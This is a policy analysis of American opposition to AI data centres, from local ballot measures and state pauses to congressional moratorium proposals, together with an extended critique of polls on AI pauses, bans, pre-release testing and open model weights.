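Local governments were already regularly rejecting data centres in September 2025. That month, Google withdrew a proposal in Indianapolis minutes before councillors were reportedly going to reject it, according to Heatmap's *Data Centers Are the New NIMBY Battleground*. In Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 residents, over a hundred people spoke against a billion-dollar project at a meeting that ran past 2 a.m. Almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*.

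Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, found that local opposition blocked or delayed 17 projects worth $98 billion between March and June 2025, up from $64 billion in the previous ten months. Nine of the 17 were only delayed, and Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) points out that construction was booming, so there were more projects to oppose.

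On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose tighter limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people where a project was already under way and local leaders argued that restrictions would cost the town revenue. *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* (Trish, 2026) puts the average margin across the measures at 49 percentage points. Some published totals are higher, such as Ballotpedia's count of 46 results for limits out of 47, which covers the whole year (Chen, 2026, *Election results 2026*).

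Ohio had the most ballot measures on data centres. The table shows five of them, with unofficial results from WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

| Place | What voters approved | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Trenton | A ban on data centres over 25 megawatts | 80% |
| Urbana | A ban on data centres over 7.5 megawatts | 77% |
| Hubbard | A ban on all data centres | 76% |
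| Perry | Noise rules, and a bond from developers who seek tax breaks, to back their promises on jobs and revenue | 87% |
| Grove City | A citywide vote on any project that covers at least 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts or uses over 500,000 gallons of water a day | 54.6% |

Some places chose pauses of about 180 days. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). In Piqua, Ohio, voters also removed three city commissioners who had approved a Meta data centre, as WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports.

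These very large majorities came from a small electorate. Slade, Stockton and colleagues counted about 266,000 votes nationwide, 77% of them for restrictions, in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, an article for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union. Residents started more than half of the measures, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), and they probably did so mostly where a developer had already proposed a project.

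The common cap of 25 megawatts keeps out the biggest campuses, but a company could still train a very capable model under it. If an H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, a data centre at the cap could run nearly 18,000 of them. At half their peak speed, they would reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about two weeks.

### Pauses by states and proposals in Congress

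In July 2026, New York became the first state to pause large data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul's order halts state environmental permits for up to a year for projects that would use more than 50 megawatts, except hospitals, research centres and educational facilities, according to WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026). Officials are to write environmental standards in the meantime. They may still issue permits for applications they had already judged complete, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). The legislature has passed a stricter bill with a 20-megawatt threshold, and WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026) reports that Hochul has until the end of the year to decide on it.

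Other states have acted more narrowly. Oregon paused certain permits, and Texas stopped connecting new data centres to its grid during an energy audit.

In March 2026, Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, proposed a national moratorium that would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation and explicitly lifted the ban. WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze* lists what that legislation might cover, including electricity bills, the environment, job losses, union labour and federal oversight of AI systems. Sanders also mentioned "our very survival as human beings", so the case for the bill combined local complaints with fear of catastrophe from the start.

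Most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea of a moratorium on AI data centres, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, said he would not help give China the lead in AI. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, predicted that a moratorium would eliminate hundreds of thousands of jobs.

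A national moratorium on data centres gained support after the midterms. Senator Hawley urged fellow Republicans to back one before they lost their majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). On 17 November, leading and incoming House Democrats also called for one, as reported in Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

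### How strong the opposition is and what drives it

Gallup first asked Americans in March 2026 whether they favoured or opposed an AI data centre in their area. The results, published in May, showed 71% opposed, including 48% strongly opposed, and 27% in favour (The Washington Times, 2026). Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise* reports that the reasons respondents gave included water use (18%), energy use (18%) and higher utility bills (15%).

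The election analysts at the Cook Political Report found similar opposition in a poll of voters in 37 swing districts before the midterms. Common Dreams reports that 63% would oppose a data centre in their community, including 44% who were strongly opposed, while 28% would favour one.

People who do not want a data centre nearby may still accept one elsewhere, or under better rules. *Data Center National Polling* (2026), published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports a Morning Consult poll of 2,202 registered voters taken on 17–19 July. In the poll, 42% said data centres bring benefits but need stronger rules, 29% said communities should limit construction, and 14% said communities should support it. The publisher's headline figure of 71% combines the first two groups, and most of those people chose stronger rules over limits.

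Support for a temporary pause is higher. Working Families Power, a progressive advocacy group, commissioned a poll of 2,511 working-class registered voters, whom it identified by income, education, type of work, home ownership and financial security. The New Republic reports that 60% wanted to pause construction to study the effects of data centres. Presenting the pause as time for study probably raised support, since few people object to research.

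Opposition to local data centres varies little with whether people use AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* found that 64% of people who do not use AI opposed a local data centre, compared with 60% of light users and 60% of heavy users, even though heavy users were more optimistic about what AI would do for the country.

Some of the worries are better founded than others. Understanding AI argues that data centres use little water compared with farms and factories, but they use a lot of electricity, and other customers sometimes pay for part of the grid upgrades. The Union of Concerned Scientists identified 130 transmission projects in one seven-state region that were approved in 2024 solely to connect private data centres.

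### William Lawrence's campaign in Michigan

William Lawrence, a Democrat and co-founder of the climate group Sunrise Movement, ran for Congress in Michigan's evenly divided 7th district. He had protested against data centres since autumn 2025, when developers proposed several in the area. One possible site was next to Mason, a city of about 8,000 people that was discussing a $1 billion project.

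On 17 September 2026, soon after the warnings from Anthropic's staff, Lawrence announced a plan that called for a federal data-centre moratorium, a pause in developing advanced AI, treaty talks and independent safety reviews of new models. Lawrence said that even a 1% chance of human extinction "would be too great", according to WKAR's *Lawrence calls for pause on advanced AI development, federal jobs program* (2026). Michigan Public's *Will Lawrence rolls out plan for regulating Big Tech, data centers* (2026) quotes him describing the data centres as part of "a mass unemployment machine" that experts feared could wipe out humanity.

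Lawrence made the same connection at a Mason council meeting, where he told councillors that AI companies saw a significant chance that what they wanted to build there would kill everyone. This was a stretch, because a data centre may never train a frontier model. But he won over some unlikely supporters. CBS News' *AI fears are fueling progressive Democrat's campaign in Michigan's 7th Congressional District* quotes Emerson Hyde, a Republican farmer, who asked, "Right now, what's a bigger fight — a data center or socialism?", and a conservative independent who said he was "kind of a one-issue voter". None of the residents quoted gave extinction as a reason for supporting Lawrence.

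The Republican incumbent, Tom Barrett, also wanted limits on AI and was considering international treaties, but he thought local officials should decide about data centres. Sledge (2026), in *Lesson From Lansing*, attributes Lawrence's victory to both his opposition to data centres and a national swing to the Democrats. The result shows that a candidate can call for a pause in AI development and still win a swing seat, but it is poor evidence that this position won Lawrence votes.

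### The case for an alliance

AI-safety campaigners need allies because they are few. In March 2026 the largest AI-safety protest in American history drew about 200 people to San Francisco, while hundreds had attended the planning meeting in Howell Township. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the movement may be able to get what it wants only by broadening its base. Opponents of data centres could supply organisers and voters from both parties. In return, safety campaigners could give them a reason to oppose construction everywhere, not only near their homes.

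In *I was Zohran’s campaign manager*, themayadecline (2026), who managed Zohran Mamdani's general-election campaign for mayor of New York, sees both causes as fights against corporate power. On this view, AI companies would resist any law that greatly reduced the risk of extinction, because it would also reduce their profits, so safety campaigners should learn from people who have fought large companies before.

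A moratorium could also give campaigners bargaining power. Under the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, companies that wanted to build again would have to accept a law regulating AI. An earlier edition of Gage's guide, in *The AI Factions*, calls the moratorium movement the main "people-power lever" of AI populists, who care most about who controls the technology. It adds that some of them think the moratorium is the wrong fight.

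### Why the two movements may part

Talking Points Memo describes fear of AI and opposition to data centres as "two distinct channels of opposition". The environmental group Food & Water Watch has a petition, *Congress*, that asks supporters to back the national moratorium. The petition cites water, energy bills and the climate, but not catastrophe from AI. Angela Huffman, who organised against data centres in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, says she does not oppose AI in general.

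The two groups also distrust some of each other's arguments. Many safety advocates think the water problem is exaggerated, while some people on the other side dismiss talk of extinction as industry hype. In February, PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, held a joint protest in Britain with a left-leaning group called Pull the Plug. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction, attended and later complained of a "generic lefty anti-big-tech thing" that he did not want to support.

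Companies might satisfy many local opponents without slowing AI. *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), a June poll by Global Strategy Group for the clean-energy advocacy group Climate Power, found voters receptive to data centres that run on wind and solar. The Rainey Center tested several arguments for data centres, and the most persuasive was that new ones bring their own power and recycle water. Neither poll proves that opposition would disappear, because Climate Power has an interest in its result and the Rainey Center told respondents that people had spread "a lot of lies" about data centres.

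Congress has found it much easier to agree on electricity costs than on AI. Several weeks before the midterms, the House voted 417–3 for a bill that would have asked states to consider making data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need. The Senate version failed, partly because some critics wanted stronger protection. If a law like this succeeded, it could remove one of the main objections to data centres and make it easier to build more.

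Elon Musk unintentionally illustrated the difference the day after the election, when he wrote that data centres in space were looking "pretty appealing". A data centre in orbit would not use any town's water or farmland, but someone who fears superintelligence would have no reason to prefer it. Fear of unemployment and distrust of large companies may keep the two movements together for longer, because cheaper electricity would not remove either concern.

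### Whether construction moves elsewhere

A local ban reduces total computing power only by the capacity that developers do not build elsewhere. If a town blocks a 500-megawatt data centre and the developer builds 400 megawatts in another county, the country loses 100 megawatts and gets the rest later. If the developer replaces all of it, the ban causes only a delay.

There is little direct evidence that blocked data-centre projects move elsewhere. Tech:NYC, which represents companies including Meta and Google, warned that New York's pause would encourage companies to invest elsewhere, but this was a prediction by a group that opposed the length of the pause. Texas had overtaken Virginia in data-centre growth by August 2026, according to Slade and colleagues. This does not show that projects rejected in other states moved there, since companies may have chosen Texas for many reasons.

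Developers may also be unable to replace everything they lose. National Law Review reports early market commentary that working data centres and fully approved sites are becoming more valuable because new limits reduce competition. Owners of these sites would gain much less if developers could easily build the same capacity in the next county. But demand remains strong, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. In Ohio, which has more than 200 projects planned or under construction, those with permits will largely go ahead.

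The effect also depends on what companies are short of. If they have plenty of sites but too few chips, they can put the chips in another building and lose almost no computing power. If they have chips but no electricity to run them, each rejected site could slow them down.

Statewide or national bans would leave developers fewer places to build. The campaign group Conserve Ohio hopes to put a constitutional amendment for a statewide ban on data centres over 25 megawatts on the 2027 ballot. A national moratorium would prevent companies from moving projects between states, but they could still build abroad. They could also use more of their existing data centres for training, which only a cap on training itself would prevent.

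## How many people support each limit

In most polls, around 60% to 70% of Americans support pausing the development of advanced AI or banning superintelligence, and 70% to 90% support requiring tests before a powerful model is released. Pollsters have asked much less often about open weights, and the main poll on that question dates from September 2023. They have hardly ever asked about a cap on training compute.

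### General worry

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey from late September in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8% thought it was too slow. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about eight in ten also told the pollster, AP-NORC, that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Someone could give both answers and still oppose a pause, a licence and a ban.

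Questions about regulation in general are a little closer to asking about policy. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in June and July that 68% of adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% about the right amount and 8% too much. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found in August that 59% of Americans wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation.

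Even worried people may reject the strictest limits. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September survey in which most respondents feared that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Yet very few wanted to stop AI completely, and they preferred to slow it down. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China.

### Publishing model weights

In September 2023, 47% of voters opposed open-sourcing powerful AI models, 23% supported it, and 30% took neither side, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*. YouGov conducted the poll for the institute (AIPI).

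AIPI thought most respondents would not know what model weights were, so it simplified the question "at a slight cost of technical precision". The loss may have been larger than that. Someone who pictures a company publishing ordinary software might not know that the company could never withdraw the model, or that publication lets people run it privately. A fuller explanation could therefore have raised or lowered opposition. The question was also about "powerful" models, so the answers are weak evidence of views on small ones, and a voter can dislike a practice without wanting to outlaw it.

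AIPI polled voters on the subject again in June 2024. TIME reported that the results suggested voters "may be broadly skeptical" of open-source AI, but gave no percentage. The closest figure it published was that 63% would make it illegal to export powerful models to potential adversaries such as China, while 14% disagreed. AIPI again found 63% support in January 2025.

The 63% of voters who want an export ban do not necessarily oppose the publication of model weights. Arguably they should, because anyone in China can download published weights. But President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule exempted open weights, so even officials who favoured export controls did not draw that conclusion.

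The same survey found that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible. AIPI described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. Few people would want to release such tools, but the disagreement over open weights is largely about which models count as such tools and whether a ban would keep them from terrorists.

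No pollster appears to have repeated the 2023 question in 2026, even though Kimi K3 put open weights in the news for weeks. The evidence that the public supports restricting publication therefore comes from old surveys whose sponsor wants more regulation. In 2023 few voters would have heard that American start-ups depended on Chinese open models, or that models could break into other companies' computers, and either fact might change their answers.

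### Computing power

Pollsters have almost never asked whether the law should forbid training runs above a certain number of operations. They have good reason to avoid the question, because most respondents would not know whether 10²⁵ FLOP is a lot. Instead, they ask about AI "smarter than humans" or more powerful than today's. People who support a ban described in those terms might still dislike the enforcement it would require, such as the monitoring of even small chip clusters that MIRI proposes.

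There is more polling on chip exports. In the AI Policy Institute's survey of 18 June 2026, for example, 66% supported the AI OVERWATCH Act. A week earlier, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported controls on exporting AI software and hardware to adversaries, according to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

Support for keeping chips from China is poor evidence of support for limiting American companies, since many people want export controls so that American companies stay ahead. Opposition to local data centres, which reached 71% in Gallup's March poll, is also poor evidence, because most opponents are worried about water and electricity. There is no comparable polling on requiring American developers to have a licence to buy or use large numbers of chips.

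### Pauses and bans

Surveys on pauses are better, though most describe the pause in favourable terms. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% of adults favoured a pause in summer 2025 (36% strongly), 16% opposed it (5% strongly) and 17% were unsure. Verasight, a survey company, told respondents that "some experts" had proposed a temporary pause on AI that could outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place, but did not mention that other experts disagreed.

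Two months later the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, found 64% support for an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it was proven safe, and 73% support for "slow, heavily regulated" development (*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, 2025). These figures add up to 137%, so at least 37% of respondents must have supported both. Perhaps they wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards, or they may have approved of anything that sounded cautious.

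The two pauses would also end under very different conditions. Congress could end Verasight's pause by passing a law, while the institute's pause might last for decades if nobody could prove that advanced AI was safe. Support for the two was almost the same, so many respondents were probably reacting to the idea of a pause and giving little thought to when it would end.

The institute's headline figure on superintelligence was again 64%, but this combined people who would never allow "superhuman AI" with people who would allow it once developers had shown it was safe and controllable. The institute reported the two groups separately for "expert-level AI", and 40% would halt it until it was safe, more than twice the 17% who would never allow it.

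The main poll on the Sanders-Casar bill, by the progressive firm Data for Progress, found likely voters in favour by 68% to 25%, with support from 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and 63% of Republicans, according to Common Dreams. Respondents had to accept or reject the bill's temporary pause and permanent ban together, so many of the 68% may have wanted only the pause. The firm published the results on 9 September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so it probably did most of its interviews before his warning made the news.

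Fear of extinction cannot explain all of this support. An October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos found that 33% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Even if the same share of Data for Progress's respondents saw a high risk of extinction, and all of them supported the bill, they would make up less than half of its supporters. Far more Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems (73%) or eliminate many jobs (65%), and either fear might lead someone to support a pause.

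Other polls asked about superintelligence without mentioning a pause. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% of registered voters in late September 2026 opposed companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. The sponsor, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, asked whether voters opposed building it, which is weaker than asking whether the government should ban it. According to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*, 63% of respondents to AIPI's September 2023 survey said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence.

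Support can be much lower. In a Politico poll in September 2026, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

### Testing before release

Testing is the most popular limit. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk. The phrase "found to pose a risk" implies that the test worked, but officials would sometimes have to decide on uncertain evidence, and support for blocking a system might then be lower.

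People seem to prefer independent testers to officials. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a Gallup survey in which 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48% wanted the government to do it, and 37% wanted the company itself to do it. Respondents could pick more than one. The outside assessors in the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts fit these preferences better than the government evaluators in the Beyer draft.

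In the same Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9% preferred faster development. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which works on American competitiveness in technology and so had little reason to exaggerate support for slowing down. But the question combined AI safety with data security, so a respondent worried mainly about stolen bank details could have chosen the same answer. Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted.

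Requiring government approval is also popular when the alternative is no regulation. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports a January 2025 AIPI survey in which 73% wanted companies to follow safety standards and get approval from a government board before deploying advanced models. Only 7% preferred to put all responsibility on users.

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) asked 2,000 people to rate out of 10 how important it was to monitor and oversee AI that rivals or exceeds human abilities. 48% gave it a 10 and 78% gave it at least a 6. But when asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above". In January 2026, 63% of voters told Fox News (2026) that they lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

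Many people also have no opinion on specific disputes. On 18 and 19 June 2026, a week after export controls led Anthropic to switch off two models, Verasight asked its respondents whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge whether a model was safe. Thirty percent chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, while 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

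### The polls compared

All the polls in the table are American. Where a question asked respondents to choose between two policies, the result shows the share who chose each.

| Limit | Sponsor | Date | Sample | What the question proposed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | AI Policy Institute | 2–6 Sept 2023 | 1,118 voters | Open-sourcing powerful AI models | 23% support, 47% oppose |
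| Model exports | AIPI, in TIME | Late June 2024 | 1,040 Americans | Making it illegal to export powerful models to potential adversaries | 63% support, 14% oppose |
| Chip exports | AIPI | 18 June 2026 | 1,023 likely voters | The AI OVERWATCH Act | 66% support, 13% oppose |
| Pause | Verasight | 30 July–4 Aug 2025 | 1,509 adults | A temporary pause on AI that can "outperform humans at most tasks", until stronger regulations are in place | 67% support, 16% oppose |
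| Pause | Future of Life Institute | 29 Sept–5 Oct 2025 | 2,000 adults | An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% support |
| Pause and superintelligence ban | Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | Published 9 Sept 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | The Sanders-Casar proposal | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Superintelligence ban | AIPI, in Vox | Sept 2023 | 1,118 voters | Regulation that actively prevents superintelligence | 63% support |
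| Superintelligence | Bryson Gillette, in Mousicos | Late Sept 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything | 58% oppose |
| Government approval | AIPI, in Transformer | 19–21 Jan 2025 | 1,228 respondents | Safety standards and approval before deployment, or no regulation | 73% standards, 7% no regulation |
| Testing | Verasight | 18–19 June 2026 | 1,690 adults | Independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment | 89% support, 11% oppose |
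| Power to block | Verasight | 18–19 June 2026 | 1,690 adults | Federal authority to block the release of a system found to pose a risk | 80% support |

### How pollsters find respondents

Pollsters recruit a probability panel by choosing people at random. The ABC poll used one, Ipsos's KnowledgePanel. Ipsos draws addresses at random from the US Postal Service's list, mails invitations to the adults who live there, and gives a device and internet access to households without a connection (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2026). AP-NORC uses a similar panel. AIPI found its June 2026 respondents on opt-in panels, which people volunteer to join, often in return for small rewards.

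Pollsters partly correct for an unrepresentative sample by weighting it. If young men are 10% of the population but 5% of the sample, each young man's answers count double. This works only if the young men who volunteered think like those who did not. Volunteers for online surveys may well use AI more than other people do. Annenberg found that heavy AI users were less likely than non-users to say the government had done too little (63% compared with 71%), so an opt-in panel could understate support for limits as well as overstate it.

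Differences in age patterns between polls are a reason for some caution about opt-in surveys. In AIPI's opt-in survey of June 2026, 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. The ABC poll, which used a random sample and asked a different question, found younger adults more negative, with 65% of those under 30 thinking AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. The different questions may explain this, and Fox's random-sample poll in January also found older voters more likely to say the use of AI was moving too fast. But young people who volunteer for surveys may also differ from other young people.

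The published margin of error does not cover this problem. For a simple random sample of *n* people, in which a share *p* gives a certain answer, the margin at 95% confidence is about:

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a random sample of 1,007 people, with *p* at 50%, the margin of error is 3.1 percentage points. AIPI reports 4.2 for its June 2026 survey of that size, probably because weighting makes some people's answers count for more, which leaves the sample about as precise as a random one of 540. The lead of 47% to 23% on open-sourcing is still too large to be luck. The margin of error doesn't account for volunteers differing from everyone else or misunderstanding the question.

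The polls with the best samples have mostly measured worry about AI and general support for regulation. The polls on publishing model weights relied on online respondents or quota-like weighting. Verasight recruits its panel both randomly and through online advertising.

### How sponsors and wording affect the answers

A sponsor chooses the questions, the alternatives and which results to publicise. In AIPI's poll, 73% chose safety standards and government approval over no regulation of developers, a position few people hold. Rutgers offered a more reasonable-sounding alternative to strict regulation, minimal regulation to promote innovation, and 25% chose it. Strict regulation still won, but by 34 points, compared with 66 for AIPI's option.

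The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found 64% support for pauses. A survey that Verasight funded itself found slightly more, so the institute's involvement probably does not account for most of that support. Nobody has provided a similar check on AIPI's figures for open weights.

Leaving out a "not sure" option can also raise reported support. Verasight found 89% in favour of independent review and 11% against, with nobody recorded as undecided. When AIPI asked in June 2026 about mandatory safety testing before release, 71% were in favour, 13% were against and the rest were unsure. Among those who took a side, 85% were in favour, close to Verasight's 89%. The two surveys probably found similar opinions, but AIPI's gives a better estimate of how many people had an opinion.

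Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them, especially if they have not thought about the subject before. If 60% of people really agree with a statement, 25% disagree, and 15% would agree with anything, the pollster will record 75% agreement. If the pollster reads the opposite statement instead, 40% will agree.

People's habit of agreeing with statements probably inflates the highest figures in AIPI's June 2026 survey. When AIPI asked people to agree or disagree with statements, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, and 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. The second figure is high partly because an off switch sounds sensible and AIPI mentioned no downside. A pollster could separate real support from the habit of agreeing by reading the statement to half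 the sample and its opposite to the other half.

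## Whether support survives counterarguments, new wording and time

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked 1,007 likely voters to compare approaches to AI regulation, two at a time. A temporary ban on building more powerful systems beat no regulation by 63% to 17%, but lost to mandatory safety standards by 66% to 21%. Support for a ban depended on the alternative offered, so campaigners for a ban and AI companies could each cite the result that suits them.

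### Second choices

The table shows six of the pairings, with party figures from the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). The remaining respondents were unsure.

| Choice offered | All voters | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 73% to 11% | 56% to 24% |
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 82% to 7% | 77% to 9% |
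| Mandatory standards, or the temporary ban | 66% to 21% | 64% to 26% | 69% to 18% |
| No new local data centres, or data centres with no AI rules | 57% to 21% | 63% to 19% | 49% to 30% |
| Local data centres with AI safeguards, or none | 47% to 38% | 44% to 44% | 54% to 29% |
| Local data centres with AI safeguards, or with no AI rules | 73% to 6% | 72% to 8% | 76% to 6% |

If the same people answered both questions about the ban, at least 42% of voters chose it over no regulation but did not choose it over standards. They make up at least two-thirds of the 63% who chose the ban over no regulation. So for most of that 63%, the ban was a second choice that they would accept if the alternative were no regulation.

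This may explain much of the 68% support that Data for Progress found for the Sanders-Casar bill. The poll offered no alternative to the bill, and many respondents may have supported it because they wanted Congress to do something. If Congress were also considering a testing bill, the same voters might be content with that.

The AI Policy Institute similarly interprets the preference for a ban over no regulation as a rejection of leaving AI ungoverned. Its director, Daniel Colson, had already argued in 2024 that voters wanted a "third way" between stopping AI and giving companies free rein, according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*. But the institute campaigns for roughly that third way, and it wrote all the options respondents chose from.

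The wording also favoured standards over the ban. AIPI says it paired each option with its strongest objection, but the question about standards and the ban included no objection to either. It described the standards as including guardrails to stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or from evading human control. A voter could easily take this as a promise that the guardrails would work. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows how to build guardrails that would hold a superintelligence, and the result might have been closer if the question had mentioned this doubt.

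Support for a local ban on data centres fell less. When AIPI added safeguards to the alternative, support dropped from 57% to 38%, so the ban kept about two-thirds of its supporters, while the ban on more powerful AI kept only a third. But the safeguards covered AI safety, security, transparency and help for workers who lose their jobs, and left out water and electricity bills, which bother most opponents of data centres. An offer to pay for grid upgrades might have won over more people.

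### Adding the case against

AIPI did include objections in its questions about individual proposals. It told respondents that critics thought testing would slow innovation and give the government too much influence over AI companies. Given these objections, 59% supported having government experts test advanced models for national security risks, and 23% opposed it. Support was 65% for a formal review process before release and 71% for a bill that would make companies test their own models.

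Most respondents therefore supported testing even after reading a brief argument against it. The 12-point range may partly reflect who would do the tests, since Gallup also found that people trusted independent experts more than the government. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support tests by government experts (65% compared with 56%), while 72% of each group supported the bill on company tests. Perhaps some Democrats did not want to give the Trump administration more power.

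One sentence from unnamed critics is a weak test compared with months of television advertising. A survey published by the University of Maryland (2025) in August 2025 went further. Its questionnaire, by the Program for Public Consultation (2025), began with a briefing that included the views of experts who feared AI programs could become uncontrollable and cause massive harm, and of others who thought these fears exaggerated. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation might harm innovation, but majorities of both parties still favoured all five proposals for domestic regulation that the survey took from Congress. People can evidently find an objection reasonable and still think the risk matters more. However, the survey measured opinion after a careful briefing, which most voters will never get.

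The best-known early test of pause wording was an online survey of 2,444 American adults by the research organisation Rethink Priorities in April 2023. YouGov had just asked different versions of a question about the open letter calling for a six-month pause, and found 58% to 61% in favour and 19% to 23% against. One version mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, while Rethink Priorities said only that "some" had and added that others disagreed.

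Rethink Priorities designed its survey to avoid prompting people, and support for the pause fell to 51%, with 25% opposed, 20% neutral and 4% unsure. The drop may not be due to the fairer wording alone, because YouGov had also tried a version with an opposing argument and still found 60% support and 21% opposition. The two organisations recruited people differently, and Rethink Priorities offered a neutral option, which may have attracted people who would otherwise have said yes. The pause had a clear lead under either wording. Among those who took a side, 67% supported it in Rethink Priorities' survey and 74% in YouGov's balanced version.

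Other questions in the same survey show how far results can differ between pollsters. Monmouth University found in January 2023 that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, while Rethink Priorities later found 48%. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people imagine something frightening, and the two surveys offered different answer options. Even with very similar wording, Monmouth found 55% in favour of an AI regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, while Rethink Priorities found 70%. A ten-point gap between two pollsters is therefore poor evidence that the public has changed its mind.

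### The argument about China

A Politico poll question included an argument against a pause. The research firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults online on 13–15 September 2026 whether AI was already advanced enough that developers should pause, or whether they should keep building more powerful models because of the potential benefits. A pause was the choice of 48%, while 31% wanted developers to keep building and 22% did not know.

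That is well below the 64% to 68% that other pollsters found when they asked about a pause on its own. Politico's timing should have raised support, since Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic the week before and Amodei had just published his essay. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that only 26% of respondents thought AI leaders were warning about extinction as a marketing stunt, so doubts about their motives do not seem to explain the lower figure. More likely, some people who support a pause in other polls are not thinking about what they would give up.

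The Blaze reports that Trump voters favoured the pause by 44% to 40%, while Harris voters favoured it by 58% to 28%. The difference was not mainly about how dangerous they thought AI was, since 17% of each group thought it would almost certainly destroy humanity.

Goddard notes that Americans were also split when Politico asked about slowing down at the risk of falling behind. Almost half of Trump voters thought the United States must not fall behind even if staying ahead meant taking risks, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the poll.

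Public First put the questions to more than 2,000 people in each of five other countries: Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Across all six, support for a pause ranged only from 45% to 51%, and support for continuing from 31% to 40%. In Britain and Canada, 53% would accept falling behind in exchange for guaranteed safety, according to the Hungarian newspaper Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026). However, neither country leads the world in AI, so its people would be giving up less than Americans would, and no real pause comes with a guarantee of safety.

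Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes new technology, told reporters that people's fear of AI exceeded their experience with it, because a third of respondents had rarely or never used it. But inexperience cannot explain most of the worry, since Annenberg found that 63% of heavy AI users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

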